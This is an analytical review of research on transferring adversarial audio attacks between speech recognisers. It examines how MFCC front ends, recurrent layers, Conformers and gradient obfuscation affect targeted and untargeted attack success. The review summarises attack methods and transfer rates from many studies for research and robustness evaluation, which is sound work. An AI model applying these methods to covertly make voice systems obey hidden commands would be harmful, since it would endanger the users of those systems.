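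Better attacks raise the ImageNet figures. When Liu and colleagues attacked four classifiers together, 11% to 46% of the examples produced the target label on the fifth. *On Success and Simplicity* reports that simple targeted attacks can transfer surprisingly well if they run for more steps than usual. Still, rates near 100% are more typical of MNIST, and perhaps of near-identical models, than of images in general. Differences in task difficulty may therefore account for part of the gap that the ablation was meant to explain.

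### Twins, loudness and missing error bars

In every experiment the surrogate and the victim had the same design, so removing a component removed it from both. The results therefore don't show whether a recurrent layer, for example, protects the victim or makes the surrogate less useful. The difference matters to an attacker, who controls only the surrogate.

Real surrogates also differ from their victims in more ways than these five copies did. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used the basic iterative attack to make examples on one convolutional ImageNet classifier and counted any wrong label as a success. The examples fooled three other convolutional networks 18% to 37% of the time and four transformers 8% to 16% of the time. If architecture matters as much for speech, all seven rates overstate how often an attacker would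 succeed when guessing the victim's architecture.

If the five copies shared a seed and all their settings, they presumably differed only because of rounding and similar accidents during training. A component that makes training more sensitive to such accidents would make the copies differ more and lower the transfer rate. This effect would be real, but it might disappear between two models that were different from the start.

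A bigger problem is that Abdullah and colleagues didn't limit the size of the perturbations or report how large they were. If the version without a recurrent layer needed louder perturbations to reach a confidence of 0.99, some of the rise from 42% to 88% would come from the loudness.

Liu and colleagues dealt with the same problem by reporting the average distortion beside every transfer rate. They also tried random noise on their 100 test images, and it never produced a target label. The ablation has no such comparison, so it is unclear how many victim models would have switched their output to the target under any equally loud disturbance. It is also unclear whether a listener would have heard a trace of the target digit in the altered recordings.

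The rates have no error bars either. The 4,050 examples are a smaller sample than they seem because each run could contribute up to ten, so they may come from as few as 405 runs, or 81 per surrogate. Treating the 405 runs as independent trials gives a margin of about ±5 percentage points around the control's 42%. This margin excludes variation between trained models, for which the ablation has no figure.

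A later experiment gives some idea of that variation. Olivier and colleagues trained five small Conformers, which combine a transformer with convolutions, and attacked each one 100 times to make it put the word "But" in front of the correct transcription. Across the 20 pairings, the average transfer rate was 18%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If the digit recognisers varied by a similar amount, even the smallest change in the table, 18 points, is too large to be noise. The directions of the changes are therefore probably right, but their exact sizes are less certain, as is any ranking that depends on a few points.

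Testing one change at a time also leaves combinations of changes unmeasured. Replacing the recurrent layer added 46 points, and switching to a single label added 57. The two gains cannot add up, since the total would be 145%. The two changes may remove the same obstacle, or one component may matter only while the other is in place. Six factors with two settings each give 64 combinations, which would take 320 models at five copies each. That is a lot of training, but these models are tiny, and testing a few well-chosen pairs would have helped. The combinations matter because newer recognisers, such as wav2vec 2.0, change several components together.

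### From nine digits to whole sentences

Abdullah and colleagues concede that their control is "too simple for the real-world", but give two reasons why its results should apply to real systems. The first is that the small recogniser has the same pipeline as the systems that attack researchers usually study, and the components that lowered transfer are ones that real recognisers need or use to improve accuracy. The second is that real systems are more complex in each respect. They use LSTMs instead of plain recurrent cells, their training data contain hundreds of thousands of different words, and an average English sentence has about 15 words, compared with four in the longest test. If each factor keeps lowering transfer as it grows, transfer should fall from 4% towards zero.

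This argument fits the zero-transfer results on DeepSpeech, but those results were known before the ablation and prompted it, so they are weak confirmation. Removing the recurrent layer more than doubled transfer in the small recogniser, but transfer stayed at 0% in wav2letter, a full-size recogniser without one. Complexity may have hidden the effect, as Abdullah and colleagues believe, or recurrence may make little difference at that scale. A 0% rate is consistent with both explanations, so the wav2letter experiment doesn't settle the matter. Their claim that the six factors "explain the near 0% transferability rate" therefore goes further than the evidence, which shows that each factor matters in a recogniser of spoken digits.

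*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) nevertheless cites the paper as evidence that targeted optimisation attacks are unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers.

No other group appears to have repeated the ablation. The closest extension is *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, which tested full-size recognisers trained on LibriSpeech. Targeted examples made on a transformer produced a WER of 96% against the target phrase on an LSTM recogniser, and examples made on an LSTM model produced 108% on a transformer, so almost none of the target phrase was transcribed. *DistriBlock* (2023) also found almost no targeted transfer between recognisers in a collection of LSTM, wav2vec and transformer models. These results support the claim that transfer is rare at full size, but they compare whole systems and so cannot show which component is responsible.

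Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, varied the attack and kept the recogniser fixed. They made 20 recordings meant to be transcribed as "turn off the light" and tested them on Baidu's commercial service as the attack progressed. With a plain attack, 2 of the 20 worked at some point. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogate during the attack, 13 did. The ablation used a single attack without dropout, so its rates may also depend on that choice.

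A more direct test on full-size recognisers seems possible. Abdullah and colleagues wrote that they had "no choice" but to use a simpler recogniser, because transfer between full-size ones never rose above zero. Yet in their earlier survey, they had seen some transfer between full-size DeepSpeech models when the target was close to the original transcription. With such targets, or targets that added the word "But", removing a component from a full-size recogniser could measurably change transfer.

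## Do MFCC features make transfer harder?

When Abdullah and colleagues replaced the MFCC stage of their digit recogniser with trainable layers, transfer rose from 42% to 60%. They concluded that MFCCs hinder transfer by removing detail. That explanation is easier to judge after following one second of audio through the MFCC stage to see what each step removes.

### From 16,000 numbers to 1,274

Settings vary between recognisers. This example uses common ones: frames of 25 milliseconds, a new frame every 10 milliseconds, 40 filters and 13 coefficients.

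At 16,000 samples a second, each frame contains 400 samples and starts 160 samples after the previous one. Since (16,000 − 400) / 160 is 97.5, one second of audio has room for 97 more frames after the first, or 98 in all. The front end fades each frame out at both ends so that the cuts do not add spurious frequencies.

A Fourier transform then describes the frame as a sum of pure tones:

> X_k = Σ over n of w_n · x_n · e^(−2πikn/400)

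Here x_n is the n-th sample of the frame, w_n is the fade, and |X_k|² is the power at 40·k Hz. A frame of 400 samples gives 201 distinct frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz. The front end keeps the power at each frequency and drops the phase, which is each tone's position in its cycle.

Next come the mel filters. The mel scale imitates human hearing, which separates low frequencies more finely than high ones:

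> mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700), with f in hertz

Each filter is a triangle that covers a band of frequencies, and the filters are evenly spaced in mels. Filter j adds up the power in its band, with weights H_j:

> E_j = Σ over k of H_j(k) · |X_k|²

With 40 filters, the lowest is about 90 Hz wide and the highest about 1,000 Hz, so the highest merges about 25 frequencies into one number.

The front end takes the logarithm of each energy, L_j = log E_j, because people hear loudness roughly in ratios. These 40 values per frame are the log-mel spectrogram. To get MFCCs, the front end applies a cosine transform:

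> c_q = Σ over j of L_j · cos(π · q · (j − ½) / 40), for q = 0, 1, …, 12

c_0 measures overall loudness, c_1 compares low frequencies with high ones, and later coefficients describe finer and finer ripples in the spectrum. Keeping only the first 13 of the 40 coefficients discards the finer ripples. The transform itself is reversible, so keeping all 40 would lose no information.

| Stage | Numbers per frame | Numbers per second of audio |
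|---|---|---|
| Waveform | – | 16,000 |
| Overlapping frames | 400 | 39,200 |
| Power at each frequency | 201 | 19,698 |
| Log-mel energies | 40 | 3,920 |
| MFCCs | 13 | 1,274 |

Many different waveforms must therefore share the same MFCCs. The simplest example is multiplying every sample in a recording by −1. All the powers stay the same, so all 1,274 features do too, and the recording sounds the same to a listener. Almost any recording can also be changed slightly in at least 16,000 − 1,274 = 14,726 independent directions without altering the features.

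Even without the phase, the powers determine most of the waveform. The frames overlap, so there are still more powers than original samples. The mel filters and the truncation cause most of the information loss.

### Does the MFCC stage smooth the model?

Abdullah and colleagues attribute their result to regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from depending on fine, accidental detail. The hand-designed filters remove spectral noise, so the network learns smoother boundaries between transcriptions, which they think make attacks less likely to transfer.

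To support this, they tracked the share of examples that transferred as the attack went on. Without MFCCs, it fell from 65% after 50 steps to 57% after 500, while with MFCCs it stayed flat. They attribute the fall to longer attacks overfitting to the surrogate, and infer from the flat rate that the MFCC stage has a regularising effect.

This evidence fits the claim that MFCCs regularise, but it does not explain why they lower transfer. If the MFCC stage protects an attack from overfitting, examples made through it should transfer better, but even after 500 steps the version without MFCCs had a transfer rate 15 points above the control's 42%. The flat line could also mean that the attack on the MFCC version had already overfitted by step 50, the first saved point.

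A smoother loss makes the victim's output harder to change, which lowers transfer, but a smoother loss in the surrogate should raise transfer. The latter is consistent with what Demontis and colleagues found for simpler surrogates. The ablation changed both models at once, so it measured only the combined effect.

On geometry alone, a shared MFCC stage should make transfer slightly easier, because it makes two models' gradients more similar. An attack on a recogniser with MFCCs can only follow gradients that pass through the MFCC stage. For any given recording, these gradients are combinations of at most 1,274 directions, which are the same for every model with that front end. If two models had nothing else in common, and all these directions counted equally, their gradients would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.028, against 0.008 in the full space of 16,000 samples. Transfer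 was in fact lower with MFCCs, so the trained layers must have had a larger effect in the other direction, perhaps because five copies trained from the same seed learned nearly the same filters.

The copies also agreed with each other two percentage points more often without MFCCs, which is compatible with that. In their vocabulary experiment, Abdullah and colleagues attribute part of a fall in transfer to a five-point fall in agreement. They don't attribute any of the rise in transfer here to the change in agreement, though two points would probably explain only a small part of it.

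The 18 points may be too low, because the versions also differed in size. The researchers acknowledge that the trainable layers made the recogniser larger, but they don't report by how much. Earlier research links larger models to less transfer. A fairer replacement would have had the same number of trainable weights, or would have kept the mel filters and removed only the cosine transform and truncation. The second option would also have shown which step matters.

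### When surrogate and victim have different front ends

An attacker who does not know the victim's front end may well choose a surrogate with a different one. The ablation did not test such a mismatch. The dimension count suggests that it should reduce transfer, because much of a perturbation computed on a raw-waveform surrogate can lie in directions that MFCC extraction discards.

The closest tests come from speaker verification, in which a system decides whether speakers are who they claim to be. In *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) made adversarial examples on a model that used mel spectra, converted them to audio and tested them on a model that used MFCCs. The second model's accuracy fell from 81% to 62%, and it accepted 46% of impostors, up from 16%. Attacking the MFCC model directly lowered its accuracy by 62 points,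 compared with 19 points for the transferred examples.

The attack still works despite the mismatch, though less well. The comparison does not show that the features weakened it, because the direct attack also used the victim's own gradients and did not have to be converted to audio. To isolate the effect of the features, Kreuk and colleagues would have needed a second MFCC model as a surrogate.

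Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019) came nearer to that in *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems*. They used an i-vector system, an older statistical design, as the surrogate and varied its features. The victim was either another i-vector system or an x-vector system, which is a neural network. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often.

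| Surrogate | Victim | What differs | Error rate without attack | With perturbation size 5 | Highest at any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector, log power spectrum | i-vector, MFCC | Features | 7.2% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| i-vector, MFCC | x-vector, MFCC | Design | 6.6% | 57.4% | 74.3% |
| i-vector, log power spectrum | x-vector, MFCC | Both | 6.6% | 25.5% | 48.5% |

At size 5, the x-vector victim's error rate was more than twice as high when the surrogate shared its MFCCs. But perturbations of the same size aren't equivalent for MFCCs and power spectra, because the attack changed the features directly and the two have different scales. Comparing the highest error rates at any size avoids most of this problem. Li and colleagues note that plain noise pushes the error rate towards 50%, so a rate near 75% shows that the attack is pushing the victim towards wrong answers, while 48.5% may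 be little more than the effect of noise.

On that measure, a difference in features hurt transfer no more than a difference in design, and the attack failed to steer the victim only when both differed. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers passed the features straight to the victim when they matched but converted them to audio first when they didn't. The conversion alone does not make an attack fail, since the attack in the first row went through it and still reached 74.6%.

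In *QFA2SR*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also list differing features among the reasons attacks on speaker recognition transfer poorly. (This is a different team from the one behind the 2021 rebuttal.) But matching features was not enough in their experiments, where targeted attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time on most victims even when surrogate and victim shared their features, architecture, training data and scoring method.

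Comparing more models may not isolate the effect of MFCCs. *AS2T* (2022) describes a transfer study of 14 speaker recognition models with four kinds of input. Only two used MFCCs, and those two also differed from the other 12 in their training data and scoring method. Any difference in how attacks transferred to these two could come from the MFCCs, the training data or the scoring method.

Two studies of sounds other than speech tested transfer between models that take spectrograms and models that take raw waveforms, a larger difference in input, with differing results. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) reports that examples made on log-mel models transferred least to a model that took raw audio. The only ones that did transfer to it came from a model with the same network design, so both the input and the network seem to matter. In *Cross-Representation Transferability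 of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) perturbed spectrograms of music, rebuilt the audio and gave it to a classifier trained on waveforms. The classifier's accuracy fell from 78% on the original music to 28%. Some of that loss may come from rebuilding the audio, which can damage a recording even without an attack.

These experiments show that a different front end can weaken an attack but does not reliably stop it, at least when the system makes only one decision. None of them tried to make a speech recogniser output a target phrase.

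### A shared front end also helps some attackers

If two recordings produce the same features, any network that takes only those features as input will give both the same transcription. Signal-processing attacks exploit differences between how the human ear and the front end that computes these features process sound, so they can avoid the transfer problem.

Chen and colleagues, in their 2021 rebuttal, describe an early attack in which researchers converted the MFCCs of a spoken command back into audio and covered it with noise. The recogniser transcribed the command even though people could not make it out. Abdullah and colleagues list a later targeted attack that needs about ten queries and takes seconds. Such attacks should transfer between recognisers with similar front ends, because they depend little on the network, but the listener hears a burst of noise. When the ablation appeared,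 Abdullah and colleagues knew of no signal-processing attack that was both targeted and clean-sounding.

Other attacks in this family instead leave the speech intelligible and change the features. The best known is named after an error in which a recogniser transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville". Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) describe this untargeted attack in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*. It splits a recording into components, such as frequencies, removes the weakest and rebuilds the sound. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that recognisers depend on faint parts of speech that people ignore.

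One possible mechanism is the logarithm in the front end, which can turn a nearly silent change in the audio into a large change in the features. If an attack cuts the energy in a quiet mel band from 1 to 0.001, the total power of the recording hardly changes, but the log feature for that band falls by 6.9. A loud band's feature would fall by the same amount if the band lost the same proportion of its energy.

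On recordings of the 1,000 most common English words, the attack eventually caused errors on at least 85% of the words for each of five recognisers, while the audio remained comprehensible. In a separate test over the phone, 61 listeners transcribed altered speech correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 98% for unaltered speech.

The evidence that the attack transfers is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Attacks made for Google's phone-call model, the hardest of the five to fool, had an estimated 42% to 87% chance of working on the other four. For attacks made on DeepSpeech, the easiest to fool, the chance was between 3% and 31%. Abdullah and colleagues calculated these figures by assuming that an example would fool another model if it was at least as distorted as the average successful example for that model. The figures therefore mostly show that a recording distorted enough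 to fool a robust model will probably also fool a less robust one.

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* reports weaker results from a re-test of the frequency version of the attack on seven recognisers, using clean LibriSpeech recordings. At SNRs above 20 dB, where the removed sound has less than 1% of the speech's power, the attack had no significant effect on WER. At lower SNRs it had a larger effect, but a listener could easily hear the damage. Olivier and Raj point out that the original study measured distortion differently and that its published samples had poorer sound quality than LibriSpeech. The attack may work best on speech that is already difficult to recognise.

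It is also unclear how far MFCCs are responsible for this weakness. Abdullah and colleagues altered a single speech sound in a sentence and compared the transcriptions before and after, on a scale where 1 means the same words. A DeepSpeech model with MFCCs scored 0.4, and a Deep Speech 2 model that took spectrograms scored 0.7. They suggest that the features may explain the gap, although the two models also had different networks. CMU Sphinx, an older recogniser that also uses hand-designed features, was more resistant than DeepSpeech to the attack on single words. In Deep Speech 2, the largest relative changes were in the convolutional layers, which learn their filters from data, so a learned front end can evidently have the same weakness.

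### Log-mel and learned front ends

The ablation's result matters less for modern recognisers because they generally no longer use MFCCs. Older statistical models needed the cosine transform in MFCCs because they handled correlated inputs badly. Neural networks do not have this difficulty, and Chen and colleagues noted in 2021 that mel filter features without the transform were becoming dominant. The digit recogniser in the ablation was just as accurate without MFCCs, so the result gives no reason to keep them for accuracy.

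How far the finding applies to these systems depends on which step lowered transfer. A log-mel recogniser should keep most of the effect if the mel filters were responsible, but none of it if truncation was. Whisper's front end outputs 8,000 numbers for each second of audio, half the number of samples and more than six times the number in the MFCC example. The learned front end of wav2vec 2.0 outputs about 49 vectors of 512 numbers a second, or some 25,000 numbers. It need not discard anything, so if lost detail hinders transfer, attacks should transfer most easily between models of this kind.

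Outside speech, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) compared MFCCs with other hand-designed features in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*. They trained three image-style networks on sounds such as sirens and dog barks, represented as MFCCs, ordinary spectrograms or wavelets, which describe a sound through short wave shapes of different lengths. They used both targeted and untargeted attacks. Averaged over all pairings of different networks on three datasets, 58% of the adversarial examples transferred with MFCCs, 62% with spectrograms and 69% with wavelets.

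MFCCs had a lower rate than spectrograms in 14 of the 18 comparisons, which agrees with the direction of the ablation result. But the average gap is only four points, and the MFCC models were clearly less accurate, at roughly 70% for the main network against 80% to 92% with spectrograms. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also added the perturbations after feature extraction, so the MFCC stage could not filter out any of them. The experiment therefore tests only how the features affect what a network learns.

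The evidence suggests that removing MFCCs is not enough to make targeted attacks transfer between full-size speech recognisers. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, targeted attacks almost never transferred between the LSTM and transformer models. These models came from SpeechBrain, a toolkit whose standard recipes for such models use log-mel features rather than MFCCs, so something other than MFCC truncation must have been enough to block transfer. The same study did find partial targeted transfer between wav2vec 2.0 models, but they differ from the others in their pretraining as well as their front end.

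In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) guide the perturbation towards low-level acoustic features learned by speech representation models, which produce general descriptions of speech. They report that this significantly improved the transfer of earlier attacks across three modern recognisers without reducing audio quality. This makes sense if recognisers depend on similar acoustic detail whether engineers design the front end or the network learns it. The choice of front end would then matter less than whether the perturbation resembles the sounds that the recognisers have all learned to detect.

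## Do recurrent networks make transfer harder?

When Abdullah and colleagues replaced the recurrent layer of their digit recogniser with a convolution, the transfer rate rose from 42% to 88%. They had suspected recurrence partly because speech recognisers have it and image classifiers don't, and partly because earlier attempts to transfer targeted attacks between recurrent models had failed. Neither reason explains how recurrence would stop an attack from transferring.

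### How a hidden state could spoil an attack

A plain recurrent layer computes a new hidden state for each frame:

> h_t = tanh(W · x_t + U · h_{t−1} + b)

Here x_t holds the features of frame t, h_t is the hidden state, and W, U and b are weights the network learns. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1. Each state depends on all earlier frames through h_{t−1}, whereas the output of a convolution depends only on a fixed window of nearby frames.

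A perturbation in one frame therefore changes all later states. To first order, this product gives the effect of a small change at frame s on the state at frame t:

> ∂h_t / ∂h_s = D_t · U · D_{t−1} · U · … · D_{s+1} · U

D_k contains the slopes of tanh at frame k. The same matrix U appears once per frame, so a small difference between two models' weights can build up over many frames. Suppose each network has a single hidden unit, and a change in that unit's value shrinks to 95% of its size per frame in the surrogate but to 90% in the victim. After 13 frames, about a quarter of a second in DeepSpeech, 51% of the change remains in the surrogate and 25% in the victim.

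An optimisation attack adjusts the whole recording at once, so the sound it adds near the end suits the state the surrogate has reached by then. A victim in a different state may respond differently to the same sound.

Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis by comparing the hidden states of two recognisers during a transferred attack. In the example, only 8% of the change remains in the surrogate after 50 frames and 0.5% in the victim, so the difference hardly matters by then. The effect would be strongest in networks with a long memory.

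Recurrent networks also make it harder to find an adversarial example on the surrogate, according to the *SoK* survey by Abdullah and colleagues. The attacker has to pass gradients back through every time step, and the repeated multiplication can make them vanish or explode. But the ablation counted only examples that had already fooled the surrogate, so this difficulty does not directly explain the 46-point rise.

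### What else the convolution changed

The replacement had about as many trainable weights as the recurrent layer, but Abdullah and colleagues describe the original as mapping one sequence to another and the new version as repeating a one-to-one mapping, in which the network labels each short stretch of sound without using the rest.

The experiment therefore removed both the hidden state and access to distant context. An attacker faces a series of small local problems when a network labels each stretch separately, and two such networks may solve those problems similarly. If access to context, rather than the hidden state, lowers transfer, a transformer should lower it too, since it has that access without a hidden state. Replacing the recurrent layer with a small transformer, or with a convolution wide enough to cover the whole second, would have separated the two explanations.

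The number of attack steps made no significant difference to transfer in either version. If recurrence lowered transfer by letting a long attack overfit to the surrogate's hidden states, the transfer rate in the recurrent version should have fallen with more steps. As with the MFCC result, the attack may already have overfitted before the first saved point, but the results don't show that it did.

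### The untested prediction about LSTMs

Abdullah and colleagues expected the LSTMs in full-size recognisers to reduce transfer more than their plain recurrent cell did, because LSTMs have more weights. They expected the same of GRUs, which are simpler than LSTMs but have similar memory.

No published experiment on speech appears to have tested this prediction. The closest evidence comes from *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018), which tests attacks on networks that recognise actions such as a bench press. A convolutional network processed each frame, and a plain recurrent layer, an LSTM, a GRU or averaging then combined the results. The attacks were untargeted, and the table gives the share of videos that each victim network misclassified.

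| Surrogate | Plain recurrent victim | LSTM victim | GRU victim | Averaging victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 95% | 95% | 95% | 71% |
| LSTM | 84% | 100% | 97% | 77% |
| GRU | 82% | 92% | 100% | 67% |
| Averaging | 84% | 97% | 95% | 87% |

The result was the opposite of the prediction. LSTMs and GRUs were easier to fool than the plain recurrent network, and the network without recurrence was the hardest to fool. Wei and colleagues think a longer memory helps carry the perturbation forward in time.

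Their set-up favoured that outcome because, by default, they perturbed only the first 20 of a video's 40 frames. A network with memory can carry the disturbance into the unperturbed frames, while averaging across frames dilutes it. An attack on speech usually covers the whole recording, so it depends less on the victim model's memory.

*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) also found good transfer between LSTMs and GRUs, at about 85%. But in this study the plain recurrent network was the easiest to fool, and examples made on the other two fooled it every time. The paper attributes this to the network's low accuracy. Both studies counted any wrong label as a success, so neither tests the prediction about targeted attacks. They do show that recurrence, even with long memory, does not always prevent transfer.

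### LSTMs and transformers at full size

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* compares LSTM and transformer recognisers trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Olivier and Raj used one encoder-decoder model of each type, both outputting word pieces. They also used each model's encoder as a separate recogniser, with CTC in place of the decoder.

They first attacked each model directly, running the Carlini-Wagner attack for 5,000 steps on 100 recordings. Each target sentence was about as long as the recording's correct transcript.

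| Model | WER on clean speech | Targeted attacks that succeeded | WER against the target | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 17% | 14 dB |
| LSTM encoder with CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 5% | 23 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 0% | 37 dB |
| Transformer encoder with CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 0% | 40 dB |

The LSTM encoder-decoder looks far more robust than its transformer counterpart. The attack always fooled the transformer, but it failed against the LSTM on a third of the recordings, even with perturbations that had 14 times the amplitude relative to the speech.

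Projected gradient descent gave the opposite ranking. This untargeted attack, run for 100 steps on the whole clean test set, raised the LSTMs' WER more than the transformers'. Olivier and Raj found the contradiction hard to explain. The attacks differ in goal, number of steps and method, so any of the three could be responsible.

Part of the contradiction disappears because a successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one: it makes the model transcribe the recording wrongly. For each of the 100 recordings, the Carlini-Wagner attack found a perturbation at 37 dB that made the transformer output a different sentence. Where projected gradient descent left the words intact at the same loudness or higher, it missed perturbations that exist. The transformer's apparent advantage under projected gradient descent is therefore at least partly due to the weakness of that attack.

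### When gradients mislead the attacker

Researchers call this problem gradient obfuscation. A model can have adversarial examples close to every recording and still be hard to attack, because its gradients are tiny or noisy, or point the wrong way. An attack that follows those gradients can miss the nearby examples, but one that uses better steps, or no gradients at all, may still find them. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) notes that attackers can often get around the problem.

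Olivier and Raj found encoder-decoders harder to fool than encoders alone with both attacks. They suspect this may only reflect obfuscation, since the full models are deeper and depth is a known cause of it. They also ran an attack without gradients, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations and generates new ones from the best. At 20 dB, it brought all four models to a WER between 21% and 25%. The attack was too weak to rank the models reliably, but its results showed no sign of a large gap between LSTMs and transformers.

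Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) provide a clearer case in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*. They compared DeepSpeech 2, which has convolutional and recurrent layers, with a transformer on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. One attack took a single step along the gradient, and the other took seven smaller steps. The table shows the WER when both attacks could change each audio sample by at most 0.01.

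| Recogniser | Clean speech | One-step attack | Seven-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 10.9% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| Transformer | 4.4% | 65.3% | 22.6% |
| Transformer trained without label smoothing | 4.1% | 22.2% | 58.6% |

A seven-step attack should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack, since it can reach any point that the single step reaches. It did more damage on DeepSpeech 2 but much less on the transformer. Żelasko and colleagues then retrained the transformer without label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model to assign a little probability to wrong answers. After retraining, the seven-step attack did more than twice as much damage as it had before, and again did more than the one-step attack.

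This is the pattern that obfuscated gradients would produce, although the paper does not use that term. The evidence is inconclusive because both attacks targeted random phrases and the damage was a by-product. Still, anyone who ran only the seven-step attack on the first two models would have credited the transformer design with robustness that came partly from a training setting.

In *Mitigating Closed-model Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Modeling*, Yang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) attacked an LSTM-based recogniser, a Conformer and a wav2vec 2.0 model without using the models' gradients. Each attack used up to 10,000 queries. At 10 dB, the adversarial noise raised WER by an average of 23 points, while random noise of the same loudness raised it by about 0.4. The Conformer did slightly better than the other two models, and recurrence gave the LSTM-based model no visible protection.

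### Hard to attack, or hard to transfer to?

All these experiments measure how well an attacker does with access to the victim's gradients or outputs. A model's resistance to such direct attacks can differ from its resistance to transfer. DeepSpeech is easy to attack directly, yet arbitrary target phrases did not transfer even between its copies. Conversely, if a model's gradients are misleading but its decision boundaries are close, an example made on another model may fool it when a direct attack does not.

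The results of Żelasko and colleagues contain a small example of this. At a limit of 0.001, the seven-step attack raised the transformer's WER from 4.4% to 7.9% when they ran it on the transformer itself, while examples made on DeepSpeech 2 raised it to 8.0%. A direct attack that does no better than a transferred one is probably using poor gradients, although a few words in 100 recordings could account for a difference of this size.

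Obfuscation also affects the surrogate. An attacker who follows misleading gradients produces weak adversarial examples, which will do little damage to any victim. Low transfer from a transformer may therefore result from a failed attack on the surrogate, in which case it is little evidence of the victim's robustness.

The same caution applies to the transfer results of Olivier and Raj. The untargeted column gives the victim's WER against the correct text after projected gradient descent at 25 dB, so a high WER means the attack succeeded. The targeted column gives its WER against the target phrase after the Carlini-Wagner attack, so a low WER means the attack succeeded.

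| Surrogate | Victim | Victim's WER on clean speech | Untargeted: WER against the correct text | Targeted: WER against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder with CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder (same encoder) | 5% | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer encoder with CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 5% | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM encoder with CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 4% | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6% | 80% | 48% |
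| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 4% | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 3% | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 4% | 37% | 63% |

The first row is the most informative about recurrence. The two models share an encoder with identical weights, so the same recording produces the same hidden states in both. The untargeted attack transferred completely but the target phrase hardly appeared, so whatever stopped the targeted attack must lie after the encoder. The cause could be the LSTM decoder's own recurrent state, or any other difference between writing word pieces one by one and labelling frames.

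In the next two rows, untargeted examples made on the LSTM added 30 points to the transformer's WER, while examples made on the transformer added 9 points to the LSTM's. This could mean that a recurrent victim resists transfer, but it could equally mean that projected gradient descent produced weak examples on the transformer, since attacking the transformer directly did less damage than attacking the LSTM directly. Olivier and Raj did not test transfer between two separately trained LSTMs or two separately trained transformers, which would have been the closest full-size equivalent of the ablation.

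The two wav2vec 2.0 base models were fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained encoder. They have no recurrent layers, but because of the pretraining, these rows don't isolate the effect of removing recurrence.

Żelasko and colleagues also tried to transfer targeted attacks between their two recognisers. The attacks failed in both directions, with a WER of about 100% against the target. Examples made on the transformer raised DeepSpeech 2's WER against the correct transcript to 81%, while those made on DeepSpeech 2 brought the transformer's to 18%. However, the examples made on the transformer were much louder.

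Untargeted attacks can also transfer from a recurrent surrogate to a victim without recurrence when the perturbations are fairly quiet. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) used Mozilla's DeepSpeech to compute a single perturbation that could be added to any recording. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the transcription by more than half its length in characters. They then tested the same perturbation on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional design. At the lowest volume tested on both systems, the attack succeeded on 72% of recordings for DeepSpeech and 27% for WaveNet. At the highest, the rates were 88% and 63%.

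### Conformers and transducers

Many newer recognisers use a Conformer encoder, which is not recurrent, but have a recurrent part elsewhere. Most of these are transducers, which process the audio frame by frame and at each step either output a symbol or move to the next frame. A prediction network, often an LSTM, keeps track of the symbols output so far.

Lu, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, compared three recognisers with the same Conformer encoder design. The transducer and the attention-based model had LSTM decoders of the same size, while the CTC model had only a simple output layer. For each model, they looked for one four-second sound that would make it transcribe any recording as "thank you". They either added the sound to the speech or played it beforehand, and did not try to keep it quiet. They also ran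 the untargeted attack of Neekhara and colleagues.

| Recogniser | Recurrent decoder | "Thank you", sound added to speech | "Thank you", sound played before speech | WER after the untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes | 98.7% | 99.9% | 76% |
| Transducer | Yes | 1.9% | 35.7% | 88% |
| CTC | No | 0% | 0% | 106% |

The model without recurrence was the hardest to steer and the easiest to disrupt. Lu and colleagues suggest that a sound played before the speech puts the transducer's decoder into a bad state, which persists when the speech begins. The CTC model has no such state and treats each output as independent. Even four seconds of silence before the speech raised the transducer's WER from 2.6% to 4.5%, but left the CTC model's at 3.6%.

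Recurrence therefore helped the attacker here, as it did in the video experiments, but it was not the main factor. The attention model and the transducer had very different results despite using the same kind of LSTM decoder. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the attention mechanism, which attended only to the perturbed opening of the audio. These experiments don't measure transfer between models, because they made and tested each sound on the same recogniser. The sounds are "universal" only in the sense that they work on many recordings.

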